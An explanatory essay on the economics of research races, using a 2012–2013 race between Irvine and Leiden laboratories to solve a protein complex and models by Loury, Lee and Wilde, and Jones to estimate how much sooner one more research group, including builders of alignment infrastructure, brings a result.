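# Patent races, priority races and duplicated research: how much sooner one more group brings a result

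## What is a research race, and what counts as duplicated work?

In a research race, several groups work toward the same result, and the first to reach it gains more than the rest. Firms race for patents, and scientists race for recognition as the first to publish a finding. Economists have modelled these races since the 1970s. Many of their models predict that rivals will repeat one another's work, and that results will come sooner than they would without rivalry. The models also bear on the question of how much sooner one more team would bring a result, which matters to anyone thinking of joining a field or funding another team in it. People who build alignment infrastructure face this question whenever someone else might build the same thing. Alignment infrastructure means shared tools, datasets, benchmarks and test environments that help others do alignment research, which is research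 on making AI systems behave as people intend.

### A race between two laboratories

In 2012 and 2013, a team at the University of California, Irvine, and a team at Leiden University were both working out the three-dimensional structure of the same pair of proteins. The proteins are cytochrome P450cam, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down camphor, and putidaredoxin, which supplies the enzyme with electrons. Biologists wanted to know how the two fit together. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, reconstruct the race from dates in the Protein Data Bank, a public repository where structural biologists must deposit their results before a journal will publish them. The bank keeps each deposit confidential until publication, so neither team could see what the other had deposited.

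The deposit and release dates for the Irvine structure come from the bank's record *Crystal structure of Cytochrome P450cam-putidaredoxin complex* (Tripathi, Li and Poulos, 2013), and those for the Leiden structure come from its record *Crystal structure of the electron transfer complex of cytochrome p450cam with putidaredoxin* (Kikui, Hiruma and colleagues, 2013). The dates of the two journal articles come from OCA, the Weizmann Institute's protein structure browser.

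| Event | Irvine | Leiden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental data collected | 14 September 2012 | 3 February 2012 | Leiden ahead by about seven months |
| Structure deposited in confidence | 27 March 2013 | 3 April 2013 | Irvine ahead by 7 days |
| Article dated | 7 June 2013 | 13 July 2013 | Irvine ahead by 36 days |
| Structure released to the public | 19 June 2013 | 21 August 2013 | Irvine ahead by 63 days |

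A group here means any firm, laboratory or team that could produce the result on its own, whatever its size. The Irvine and Leiden teams each count as one group, although the Irvine article has three authors and the Leiden article has thirteen.

The prize is what the first group gains. In a patent race it is mostly profit. Here it was publication in *Science* and a larger share of other scientists' attention. The Irvine paper received 52 citations over the following five years, against 39 for the Leiden paper, which appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Priority is recognition as the first to disclose a finding, so it went to Irvine even though Leiden had its data in hand seven months earlier.

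Arrival time is the time until the first group produces a usable result. The Irvine team had a finished structure by 27 March, but nobody else could work with the deposited coordinates until the bank released them on 19 June, so the release date is the one that matters to the rest of the field. Measured from when Leiden collected its data, the arrival time was 502 days. A different starting point would change that number but not the gap between the two teams.

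A group's arrival rate, which economists call the hazard rate, is its chance of succeeding per unit of time, given that it has not succeeded yet. If the rate is 5 percent a month, a group that starts a month without a result has roughly a 5 percent chance of getting one by the end of that month. A group with a low rate will sometimes finish before a group with a high one.

The simplest assumption is that the rate never changes, so past work brings success no closer. This is called memoryless discovery. It is like rolling a die until a six comes up, where a player who has failed twenty times is no nearer to a six than one who has just started. Much research is clearly cumulative instead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm's hazard rate depends on its experience, meaning the total time it has spent on research and development, so a head start can matter a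 great deal. Growing crystals and interpreting X-ray data is also at least partly cumulative, yet Leiden lost despite its seven-month head start.

### Three things people call duplication

Someone who hears about Irvine and Leiden may well say that one of the teams wasted its time. That could mean any of three things, and each requires different evidence.

Duplicated work could mean only that two groups worked toward the same result before either had it, whether or not the effort was wasted. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that because nobody knows in advance which project will succeed, society generally does well to run several at once. They make an exception for research with strong economies of scale, where one large project beats two small ones.

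The value of a second group depends on how similar its approach is to the first group's. Suppose that each group has an even chance of solving a problem. If they succeed or fail independently, adding the second group cuts the chance that the problem stays unsolved from a half to a quarter. If both follow the same method and so succeed or fail together, the second group adds nothing and the chance stays at a half.

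The complaint could also mean that the later result was redundant, adding nothing to the earlier one. Knowledge is an unusual good because one person's use of a finding leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) therefore write in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* that acquiring the same piece of knowledge again has no social value. Dasgupta and Maskin build this into their model by making the benefit to society, before costs, equal to max{x₁, x₂}, where x₁ and x₂ measure the quality of what the two groups produce, so only the better result counts. They also suggest reading x as the inverse of development time, in which case only the earlier result counts.

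A result can be redundant even if the group that produced it was not. In the even-chance example, both groups succeed a quarter of the time, and the later success is then redundant. But neither group knew beforehand that the other would succeed, and having two groups meant the problem was solved at the earlier of their two dates. Dasgupta and Maskin add that independently confirming a finding differs from repeating it, and that groups that make "the same" discovery rarely produce exactly the same thing.

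Finally, the complaint could mean that the groups together did more work than a planner would have chosen. In economics, the planner is an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's costs and benefits and does not care who wins. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a society that is indifferent between a success by one team, by the other or by both, while each team strongly prefers to be the sole winner. Teams that decide on entry with the prize in mind may therefore enter in what Dasgupta and Maskin call "the wrong number", which could be too many or too few. Excess effort is the claim that there are too many. Establishing it requires an estimate of what the extra team cost and what its contribution to speed or quality was worth, because a count of teams shows neither.

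Whether the protein race involved duplicated work depends on which meaning is used. The two laboratories certainly duplicated effort, for at least six months. The Leiden result was partly redundant. Kikui and colleagues wrote that the Irvine team had found a position and orientation "essentially identical with ours", which makes the Leiden crystal structure a confirmation. But they had also determined the structure of the complex in solution, by nuclear magnetic resonance, and found signs of a second, less common arrangement of the two proteins. The Irvine team had solved the complex in both its oxidized and reduced states. We cannot tell from the dates whether the two laboratories together did too much work, because the dates don't show what either project cost or what nine weeks were worth to other biologists.

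### Replaceability, and how much later

A group's counterfactual speed-up is how much sooner a result arrives than it would have without that group. For the Irvine team, the best guess is 63 days, because without Irvine the structure would have become public on 21 August instead of 19 June. This assumes that the Leiden team would have had priority. Hill and Stein reason that this is very probably true of the runner-up when both teams have deposited a finished structure before either structure is public. The estimate could be off because the Leiden team learned during peer review that another team had beaten them. Without that news, they might have aimed for a more selective journal and waited longer for its decision. A third laboratory might also have been close behind.

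The Leiden team's speed-up, calculated the same way, was zero, because the structure would have arrived on 19 June without them. Funding Leiden may still have been the right decision, because in February 2012 nobody could have known which team would finish first, or whether both would finish. A funder at that date would have wanted the expected speed-up, which averages the actual outcome with all the others that were possible, including those in which Irvine's crystals failed and Leiden's structure was the only one for years.

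Replaceability is the related idea that a contribution is worth less if someone else would have made it anyway. The term is common in career advice, where it refers to how much would change if the next most likely candidate took the job. That candidate would usually start at about the same time, so the comparison is between two people's performance in the same post. In research, the replacement may come at any time. The zoologist and essayist Peter Medawar, whom Dasgupta and Maskin quote, claimed that if Watson and Crick had not found the structure of DNA someone else would have, "almost certainly Linus Pauling, and almost certainly very soon". The words "very soon" matter because without them the remark would be compatible with a delay of a month or of thirty years.

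Suppose a piece of software saves its users 200 hours of work a month. If a second group would have released an equivalent two months later, the first group's head start saved about 400 hours. If the second group would have taken five more years, the head start saved 12,000 hours, thirty times as much, even though someone else would have done the work in either case. These figures hold only if the benefit is steady and the two versions are equally good. When people need the result by a fixed date, a short delay that misses the date can do more harm than a longer one that doesn't.

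Once one group succeeds, the others know that the result is possible, which can help them reach it sooner. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor in which Braun and MacDonald judge that by the end of 1947 some twenty-five organizations could have made one just from knowing that it was possible. Without that knowledge, they might have taken much longer. Using the followers' speed to estimate how long the result would have been delayed without the winner therefore makes the winner look more replaceable than it was. The protein race is cleaner evidence than most because Leiden had deposited its structure more than two months before Irvine's article appeared.

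Before anyone succeeds, a new group can also displace a rival by leading it to withdraw or never start. If Leiden had heard of the Irvine project in 2012 and dropped its own, and Irvine had then needed until December 2013, Irvine's entry would have delayed the structure by some months. A counterfactual speed-up can therefore be negative, and a calculation that holds the other groups' plans fixed will leave out this effect.

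### Alignment infrastructure

Inspect is an open-source framework that the UK government's AI Security Institute built for testing language models. It runs a model through a set of tasks, scores the answers and keeps a log. Both the institute's staff and outside evaluators use it. TransformerLens is an open-source library that lets researchers read and alter a language model's internal activations while the model runs. Its users work mainly on interpretability, the study of how such models arrive at their outputs.

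The value of both tools lies in the work other people do with them, not in any finding about alignment, so a tool's arrival time is measured to the first version that outsiders can rely on. That may come well after the first public announcement. Redundancy is also harder to judge than it is for a protein, where there is one right answer. Two testing frameworks can do mostly the same things and still suit different users, and two benchmarks with the same name may measure different things. The prize is less clear too, because a developer who gives software away has no prospect of patent profits and may get little of the credit that a scientist gets for a discovery. The groups able to build a given tool may be in a waiting game rather than a race, with each preferring to use a version someone else has paid for.

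### Two lines of theory

The economics of races developed along two lines, one about patents and the other about scientific priority. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), which had circulated as a working paper since 1976, contains an early model of firms competing to innovate first. Lee and Wilde, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz, published influential models of the same kind in 1980. The work on priority began in sociology. Robert Merton argued in 1957 that a scientist's only property in a discovery is other people's recognition of having made it, and by 1961 he had assembled 264 cases of multiple discovery, according to Stein in *The Economics of Science*. *Toward a new economics of science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994) treated this reward for priority as an incentive scheme that economists could analyse as they analyse patents. Models in both lines commonly assume that the winner takes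 the whole prize, an assumption that does not fit well with the 39 citations that went to Leiden.

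## How much sooner does a result arrive when one more group works on it?

In Loury's model of a race, each firm chooses how much to spend on a project with a random completion date, and the first to finish takes the prize. If spending is fixed instead, the effect of adding one more group is simple to calculate, provided that the other groups carry on as they would have without it. Real rivals may speed up, slow down or withdraw, which can change the answer a good deal.

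### The first of several groups

Suppose n groups are working toward the same result, each with a constant arrival rate of h per month. The chance that one group still has no result after t months is e^(−ht). If the groups succeed or fail independently, the chance that none of them has a result is the product of n such terms, e^(−nht). This is the same formula with nh in place of h, so n groups together are equivalent to one group that is n times as fast.

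A group with a constant arrival rate h takes 1/h months on average. The expected arrival time with n groups is therefore 1/(nh), and the expected counterfactual speed-up from one more is

1/(nh) − 1/((n + 1)h) = 1/(n(n + 1)h).

If each group alone would need 24 months on average, h is 1/24 and the figures are as follows.

| Number of groups | Expected arrival (months) | Speed-up from the last group to join (months) |
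|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

The third group brings the result forward by 4 months, while the sixth, though equally capable, brings it forward by only 0.8 months. Once there are more than a few groups, doubling their number cuts the time saved by adding another to roughly a quarter.

Arrival times vary widely around these averages. With two groups the average is 12 months, but there is a 37 percent chance that neither has succeeded by then and a 14 percent chance that neither has after two years. Adding a third group raises the chance of a result within a year from 63 to 78 percent.

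The newcomer may be faster or slower than the others. Loury uses the fact that when several groups have constant arrival rates, the first success also has a constant rate, equal to their sum. Let H be the sum of the existing groups' rates and g the newcomer's rate. The expected arrival time falls from 1/H to 1/(H + g), and the speed-up is

1/H − 1/(H + g) = g/(H + g) × 1/H.

If two groups would each need an average of 24 months alone, the expected time to a result with both working, 1/H, is 12 months. Adding a third group that would need 48 months alone reduces this to 9.6 months, and adding one that would need 12 months alone reduces it to 6. The slower newcomer saves 2.4 months, more than half of the 4 months that a third group as fast as the first two would save.

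The factor g/(H + g) on the right is the newcomer's chance of finishing first, since Loury shows that a firm's chance is its own rate divided by the total. The other factor, 1/H, is how much longer the existing groups would need, on average, after the newcomer succeeds. Because discovery is memoryless, this is the same as their average time from the start.

### The chance of being first, times the lead

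Expected speed-up equals the chance of being first times the average lead in any race, memoryless or not. To prove it, let T be the date at which the earliest of the other groups would succeed, and X the date at which the newcomer would. Without the newcomer the result arrives at T. With the newcomer it arrives at T or X, whichever is earlier. If X is later than T, the newcomer changes nothing and the speed-up is zero. If X is earlier, the speed-up is T − X, which is the newcomer's lead. Averaging over all outcomes gives

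expected speed-up = P(X < T) × E[T − X, given X < T],

where P stands for a probability and E for an average.

The proof makes no assumption about how the dates vary, and the newcomer's date may be correlated with the others'. But T has to be the same with and without the newcomer, so the identity fails if rivals respond to the newcomer. T must also have a finite average, which it lacks if there is some chance that none of the others would ever succeed. In that case, a funder does better to ask how much the newcomer raises the chance of a result by a given date.

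In the 24-month example, the third group has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, and when it does, it leads the runner-up by 12 months on average. Multiplying the two gives the 4 months in the table. If the third group wins, its funder can fairly estimate that the grant brought the result 12 months sooner. But that figure is three times too high as an estimate for the next grant of the same kind, because the next group would also have only a one-in-three chance of finishing first.

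The average lead of a winning group overstates the expected speed-up from funding that group, always by a factor of one divided by its chance of being first. With six equal groups, the winner leads by 4.8 months on average, but each group has a one-in-six chance of winning, so the expected speed-up from funding it is 0.8 months. A funder who reviews only successful grants will always overstate the speed-up. Including losing grants in the average, each with a speed-up of zero, corrects this.

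For example, the Irvine laboratory had a 63-day lead in the protein race. If Irvine had an even chance of winning when its funders committed the money, and if 63 days was a typical lead for it, the expected speed-up was about 32 days. Both assumptions are guesses, since the lead in one race is little evidence of the average. The average lead would have been far longer if Leiden's project had been likely to fail outright.

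The identity also connects speed-ups to something researchers can observe, the gap between first and second place. Leaving ties aside, every race has one winner, whose lead is that gap, so the expected speed-ups of all the groups add up to the average gap. In a field of n equal groups, each group's expected speed-up is the average gap divided by n. With three equal memoryless groups, the gap averages 12 months, so each group's expected speed-up is 4 months.

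### When finishing times vary little

A second group helps only because it may finish before the first. If both would take exactly a year, adding the second saves no time. The earlier of two dates is their midpoint minus half the difference between them, so when two groups have identical prospects, the second brings the result forward by an average of half the difference between their finishing times.

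Much engineering is close to that. Consider a product that any competent group can build by known methods in 9 to 15 months, with every date in that window equally likely. One group takes 12 months on average. After a fraction u of the six-month window has passed, a given group is still unfinished with probability 1 − u, and all n groups are unfinished with probability (1 − u)ⁿ. That quantity averages 1/(n + 1) over the window, so the first group finishes after

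9 + 6/(n + 1) months

on average. This comes to 12 months for one group, 11 for two and 10.5 for three. The third group gains half a month. It has a one-in-three chance of being first, as before, but its average lead when it wins is only a month and a half.

If memoryless groups also took 12 months each on average, two groups would produce a result after an average of 6 months and three after 4. The third group would then bring the result two months sooner, four times the gain in the engineering case. The groups are equally fast on average in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the chance of an early success. A memoryless group sometimes succeeds in its first few weeks, and adding groups makes an early success more likely, but engineering groups can't finish before month nine, however many there are.

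The value of one more group therefore depends at least as much on the spread of possible completion times as on a schedule estimate of "about a year". People who have built similar things may be able to supply that spread. If nearly all of them took between 9 and 15 months, another group will save little time, but if some took 2 months and others 40, it may save a lot.

### How much work parallel groups use

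It seems natural that three groups would use up more work than one. In the memoryless race they don't, as long as every group stops, and stops costing money, at the first success. Each of the n groups then works for 1/(nh) months on average, and the expected total is

n × 1/(nh) = 1/h,

which does not depend on n. In the 24-month example it is 24 group-months, where a group-month is one group working for one month.

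| Number of groups | Memoryless: arrival (months) | Memoryless: total work (group-months) | Engineering: arrival (months) | Engineering: total work (group-months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 11 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 10.5 | 31.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 9.9 | 59.1 |

Each group-month in the memoryless race is like a roll of a die, with the same chance of success as every other. The expected number of rolls is the same whether one player makes them all in turn or three players roll at the same time. Two of the three groups will end with nothing, but their work was not wasted, because on average a lone group would have needed as many group-months and taken three times as long.

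In the engineering case, the third group adds 9.5 group-months of work and saves half a month. That may still be worthwhile if half a month matters enough. But the two losing groups each have a mostly finished product that is of no use to anyone, because a finished one already exists.

The extra work arises here because each group's progress accumulates and stays inside the group. Every group has to put in at least nine months of its own and can't substitute a rival's first nine months. Paying upfront can also cause waste. In Loury's model, discovery is memoryless but firms pay the whole cost in advance, so three firms spending the same amount each cost three times as much as one, no matter who wins or when. A laboratory that has to buy equipment before it can begin is in a similar position.

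Groups also waste work when they are slow to hear that another group has succeeded. If three groups are racing and the two losers carry on for two months after the first success, they waste four group-months. Secrecy and slow journals lengthen this delay. The calculation also assumes that groups succeed or fail independently, which is not true of groups with similar approaches.

Parallel work can even reduce the total group-months needed. Suppose each group's approach is equally likely to take one month or 47, so the average is again 24. If three groups choose independently, the chance that at least one picks a quick approach is seven in eight. The expected arrival time is 6.75 months and the expected total is about 20 group-months, less than one group would use alone. The total falls because groups on slow approaches can stop after a month if another group succeeds. A lone group could do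 the same only if it knew its approach was slow and was willing to start again.

### When progress adds up across groups

In all of these races, a losing group contributes nothing to the winner. But groups often publish partial results as they go and build on one another's. The standard model of this comes from the economics of growth. Earlier growth models implied that a country with more researchers would have a permanently higher growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized economies contradicts this prediction and proposed a modified model that fits the record better.

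Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the equation at the heart of Jones's model as

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

A is the level of technology, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. I is the amount of research at a given moment, measured for instance in researchers or spending, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances. The exponent λ describes how much the growth rate rises when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling research raises the growth rate by only 41 percent, so the average researcher achieves 29 percent less.

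Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this loss the "stepping on toes" effect and attribute it to duplication. Some duplication is accidental, as when two researchers independently find the same improvement in inkjet printing, and some is deliberate, as when firms race to patent a faster computer chip. Jones and Williams restrict λ to values above 0 and up to 1.

Erdil and colleagues solve the equation, and their solution gives the time that a programme takes. If the amount of research stays constant, the time needed to raise technology from A₁ to A₂ is

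(A₂^β − A₁^β) / (β × θ × I^λ).

The amount of research appears only in the denominator, raised to the power λ. So β affects how long the programme takes, but it has no effect on the proportion by which more research shortens it. If n equal groups would finish in D months, n + 1 groups will finish in

D × (n/(n + 1))^λ.

If ten groups would take 24 months to finish a programme and the exponent is 0.5, an eleventh group working from the start would shorten it by about 1.1 months, to 22.9 months. Total work would rise from 240 to about 252 group-months.

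With an exponent of 1, the saving would be 2.2 months and total work would stay at 240. The figures are the same for a memoryless race in which ten groups would produce a result after 24 months on average, because n independent groups produce results at n times the rate of one. With an exponent below 1, an additional group saves less time.

### Estimates of the exponent

Jones and Williams infer a lower bound on λ from studies of how much industries gain from research and development (R&D). In their model, the rate of return that such studies measure equals λ times productivity growth, divided by the share of output that goes to R&D. They take a return of 30 percent and an R&D share of 2.2 percent as cautious figures, with productivity growth of 1.25 percent a year, and get a lower bound of about 0.5. They ran their calculations for values of λ between zero and 1 without imposing this bound,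 which kept the results separate from those of their earlier work. They also mention a 1992 estimate by Kortum of about 0.2 but doubt it, partly because it relies on patent counts, which show no clear trend for most of the twentieth century.

In a later survey, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined published estimates using meta-regression, a statistical method for averaging studies and explaining why they differ. The average was around 0.2, which is near Kortum's figure and implies heavy losses from crowding. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labour. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, which occurs when a study's findings affect its chance of being published.

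Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, for a single piece of software, the open-source chess engine Stockfish. They measured research effort by tests per day on the project's shared testing platform, and progress by how much less computing power the engine needed to reach a given playing strength. They caution that effort may have risen when the engine looked promising, which would distort the estimate in a direction that is hard to predict.

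The same method gave a nearly useless answer for the United States economy from 1948 to 2014. The estimate was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, and Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ was zero. The number of researchers and productivity both rose so steadily that the correlation between them was 0.974, so nobody can tell from these data whether progress per researcher fell because researchers crowded one another or because ideas became harder to find. For separating λ from β, the 67 years of data provide about as much information as three independent observations.

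Such data can give a much better estimate of the ratio λ/β than of either exponent. When technology and research both grow at steady rates, the ratio equals technology's growth rate divided by research's, and it is useful for long-run forecasts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies Jones's model to AI research and relies on a ratio of this kind, without assuming that the separate exponents are constant. But the value of one more group today depends on λ alone. A field with λ = 0.2 and another with λ = 0.8 could have the same ratio, but an eleventh group would be worth about four times as much in the second.

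Some forecasters assume a value for λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 and acknowledges that λ is hard to separate from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Using 0.75 lowers its figure for β from 3.1 to 2.4, because crowding then accounts for part of the historical decline in research productivity.

| Basis for the exponent | Exponent | Months saved by an eleventh group in a 24-month programme |
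|---|---|---|
| Average of published estimates (Sequeira and Neves) | about 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Stockfish (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.39 | 0.9 |
| Lower bound from returns to R&D (Jones and Williams) | about 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Assumption in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| No crowding | 1 | 2.2 |

A saving of between half a month and two months seems reasonable for this example, though the figures are all based on spending, people or tests rather than the number of groups. An exponent below 1 may also have causes other than duplication. Erdil and colleagues note that researchers who join as a field grows may be less productive than those already there, which would lower the measured exponent even if nobody repeated anyone else's work. Stockfish is a single project with a common testing platform, so rivalry between groups is very unlikely to explain its low figure. The published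 exponents may therefore somewhat understate how much time one more group of known quality would save.

They may be too optimistic for work that has to happen in a fixed order. With an exponent of 0.5, a hundred times as many groups would finish in a tenth of the time, and there is no limit to how far the time can fall. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models people working with AI agents, draws instead on Amdahl's law from computing. If a share p of a job can be divided among N workers and the rest cannot, the job goes faster by a factor of

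1/((1 − p) + p/N).

If a job would take one group 24 months and a quarter of the work can't be divided, no number of groups can finish it in less than 6 months, and going from ten groups to eleven saves about five days. The engineering case had a similar minimum of nine months, although there each group was doing the whole job separately. The paper also cites Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late project adds communication work, which can cancel what they contribute.

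### Choosing between a race and shared progress

The race model fits best when there is one result to find, any group could find it alone, and unfinished work doesn't help rivals. Jones's model fits better when the goal requires many smaller advances and groups release theirs along the way. One way to choose between the models is to ask whether the leading group would finish sooner if it had the other groups' notes. The notes might help a little in a race to determine one protein structure. In a long effort to strengthen a chess engine, each accepted improvement becomes part of the program that everyone works on next.

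Only the winner of a race makes the result arrive sooner, but when groups' progress adds up, even a group that never leads can shorten the programme by a small but fairly dependable amount. A group with a low chance of winning is therefore a better investment in a field where groups share partial results than in one where they don't.

Experiments with AI research agents, programs that use language models to propose and test ideas, can directly compare shared and independent work because the experimenter controls what each agent can see. *AIRA_2* (2026) compared two ways of using eight graphics processors. In one, agents built on earlier solutions. In the other, each attempt started from scratch with no shared memory, and only the best result counted, much as in a race. The experimenters concluded that using the extra processors effectively required building on earlier solutions.

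*AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports a similar comparison for speeding up small programs that run on graphics processors. Agents that shared their experience and had specialized roles produced programs that ran in 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time than those from agents that explored independently. They also beat agents that shared experience but had no separate roles, by 1.3 to 33.9 percent, so sharing alone does not explain the gain. According to the paper, indiscriminate sharing can lead everyone to settle on the same idea too early.

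These agents worked for a single experimenter and had no prize to lose by sharing. Human groups competing for a patent or for priority often have reason to withhold partial results, so a field in which groups could combine their work may behave more like a race.

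## Do the other groups speed up or slow down when one joins?

Whether rivals speed up or slow down depends largely on when they pay for their research. In Loury's model, firms commit their money before the race begins, and each commits less when another firm joins. In Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), firms pay month by month until one wins, and each works harder when another joins. Both models assume that the winner takes the whole prize and that a firm's chance of discovery doesn't depend on how long it has been searching. Adding a firm generally brings the first result sooner in both models, but the gain is smaller in Loury's model, and larger in Lee and Wilde's, than it would be if the other firms kept the same pace.

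### Paying for speed in advance

In Loury's model, each of n identical firms invests x dollars once, at the start, which gives it a constant arrival rate of h(x). A firm that invests nothing has no chance of success. Returns may increase at first, as when a laboratory needs some minimum equipment, but eventually each extra dollar adds less to the rate than the one before. The prize is worth V on the day a firm wins it.

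To any one firm, all that matters about the others is their combined arrival rate, H. If the firm discounts future income at a rate of r, its expected profit is

V × h(x)/(h(x) + H + r) − x.

Discounting at rate r has the same effect as adding a rival with an arrival rate of r, because delay reduces the value of the prize. If firms are patient enough to ignore discounting, the fraction is the firm's chance of finishing first. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) notes that the race is then equivalent to a Tullock contest, a standard model in which a contestant's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort.

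The firm's best response is the investment that maximizes its profit given H. At that point, the last dollar raises the expected prize by exactly one dollar:

V × h′(x) × (H + r)/(h(x) + H + r)² = 1,

where h′(x) is the extra arrival rate that one more dollar buys. As H grows, the fraction in this equation first rises and then falls, and the turning point comes where H + r equals h(x). A firm that is faster than all its rivals put together therefore invests more when they speed up, because the race has become closer. A firm that is slower than its rivals combined invests less.

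Equal firms are never in the first position, because each faces n − 1 rivals as fast as itself, so H is at least as large as h(x) as soon as there are two firms. With more rivals, extra effort improves a firm's chance of winning by less. In a race between two equal firms without discounting, a firm that raises its arrival rate by 1 percent improves its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points. With six equal firms, the same increase adds only 0.14 points.

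Loury concludes that each firm invests less as n grows, but that the expected time to the first success, 1/(n × h(x)), still falls, because the newcomer adds more to the total rate than the others take away. This result requires a stability condition, that the others cut back only slightly when one firm does slightly more research.

To see why it matters, suppose that each firm cuts its own rate by a fraction s of any small rise in its rivals' combined rate. Treating n as if it could vary smoothly, and solving for the new equilibrium, the total arrival rate changes by

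h × (1 − s)/(1 + (n − 1)s)

per firm added. The total rises as long as s is below 1. If one firm speeds up and the cuts by the n − 1 others come to less than the original increase, then (n − 1)s is below 1, and so is s. When research has diminishing returns throughout, s is always below a half and the total rate is sure to rise. Real doubt arises only where bigger budgets bring increasing returns, since a firm that trims its budget there may lose a great deal of speed.

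### Paying until someone wins

In Lee and Wilde's version, x is spending per month, and it ends for every firm when any of them succeeds. Each firm also pays a fixed cost F at the start. Its expected profit is

(V × h(x) − x)/(h(x) + H + r) − F.

The fixed cost doesn't depend on how fast the firm works, so it affects whether the firm enters but not its pace afterwards. Now the total a firm spends on speed depends on how long the race lasts. A new rival makes each firm less likely to win, but also shortens the time each firm expects to keep paying.

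Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, attributes the two models' disagreement to this difference. In Loury's model, a new rival lowers a firm's expected reward but not its cost, so the firm unsurprisingly invests less. In Lee and Wilde's model, a new rival lowers both, and on balance each firm spends at a higher rate.

When a rival enters, each firm still racing works harder because winning now gains it more. Let J be the value to a firm of still being in the race, counting its chance of the prize and its remaining costs. A firm that succeeds today receives the prize, V, and gives up J. It should therefore raise its arrival rate until the monthly cost of a small further increase equals that increase times V − J. Hoernig (2004), in *On the Community Patent*, proves that this rule is both necessary and sufficient for a best response in Lee and Wilde's race. A rival's entry lowers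 J because it worsens the prospects of every firm still racing. V stays the same, so V − J rises.

This reasoning doesn't apply in Loury's model, where firms spend their money up front and so save nothing by winning early.

Because each of Lee and Wilde's firms responds to the others by speeding up, their responses reinforce one another. A newcomer makes the existing firms work harder, which gives each of them a further reason to work harder. The escalation dies out if going faster becomes expensive quickly enough. Hoernig's stability condition is

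(r + h + H) × c″(h) > (n − 1) × (J − L),

where c″(h) measures how steeply the cost of extra speed rises and L is what a losing firm receives, which is zero in Lee and Wilde's model. With more firms or a more valuable race, costs have to rise more steeply to satisfy it.

### The same race under both rules

To see how much the response matters, suppose that the arrival rate is proportional to the square root of spending, so that doubling the rate takes four times the spending, and that nobody discounts the future. There must be at least two groups, because a lone group would then have no reason to hurry and would spend almost nothing. The figures below are illustrative calculations from the two models' assumptions, not results that Loury or Lee and Wilde reported.

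Write the cost of an arrival rate h as c × h². Under Loury's rule, a group's profit is V × h/(h + H) − c × h². Setting its derivative to zero gives

V × H/(h + H)² = 2c × h.

With equal groups, H is (n − 1)h, and the solution is h = √(V/2c) × √(n − 1)/n. The total rate, n × h, is therefore proportional to √(n − 1).

Under Lee and Wilde's rule, c × h² is spending per month and a group's profit, before any fixed cost, is (V × h − c × h²)/(h + H). Setting its derivative to zero gives

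V × H = c × h² + 2c × h × H.

Substituting (n − 1)h for H again gives each group's rate as h = (V/c) × (n − 1)/(2n − 1). This rate rises from a third of V/c with two groups toward half of V/c as n grows. Both examples meet their stability conditions for every n ≥ 2. Reinganum's own model, in which firms can change their pace over time, gives the same factor, (n − 1)/(2n − 1), when there is no deadline after which firms give up.

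Expected arrival time is one divided by the total rate, so each added group cuts it by the following percentages.

| Number of groups | Rivals don't respond | Rivals pay in advance (Loury) | Rivals pay until someone wins (Lee and Wilde) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 3 | 33% | 29% | 44% |
| From 3 to 4 | 25% | 18% | 30% |
| From 4 to 5 | 20% | 13% | 23% |
| From 5 to 6 | 17% | 11% | 19% |

If two groups would take 12 months on average, a third saves 4 months when the others keep a fixed pace, about 3.5 months when they pay in advance and slow down, and about 5.3 months when they pay as they go and speed up. If five groups would take 4.8 months, a sixth saves about 0.8, 0.5 or 0.9 months in the same three cases. In this example, the number of groups already at work matters more than how they react, since a sixth group saves less time even if the others speed up than a third group does if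 they slow down.

The reactions are moderate. When a third group joins two others, each of the original two lowers its arrival rate by 6 percent under Loury's rule and raises it by 20 percent under Lee and Wilde's. The speedup under Lee and Wilde's rule shrinks in a crowded field because each group is already close to its limiting pace, and a sixth group makes the other five only 2 percent faster. The slowdown under Loury's rule still matters when there are many groups, since one more then cuts the expected time by only about half as much as it would if the others didn't react.

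That halving resembles the effect of a crowding exponent λ of 0.5 in Jones's model, but in Loury's race it happens because the groups spend less. They work independently and lose nothing to crowding. A researcher who counted groups and ignored their budgets could mistake the effect of lower spending for duplicated effort.

Budgets can also mislead when groups pay as they go. After the third group joins, each group spends 44 percent more per month, but its expected total cost falls from about 17 percent of the prize to about 13 percent because the race is so much shorter. Someone who looked only at the total cost of finished projects would wrongly conclude that the groups had slowed down.

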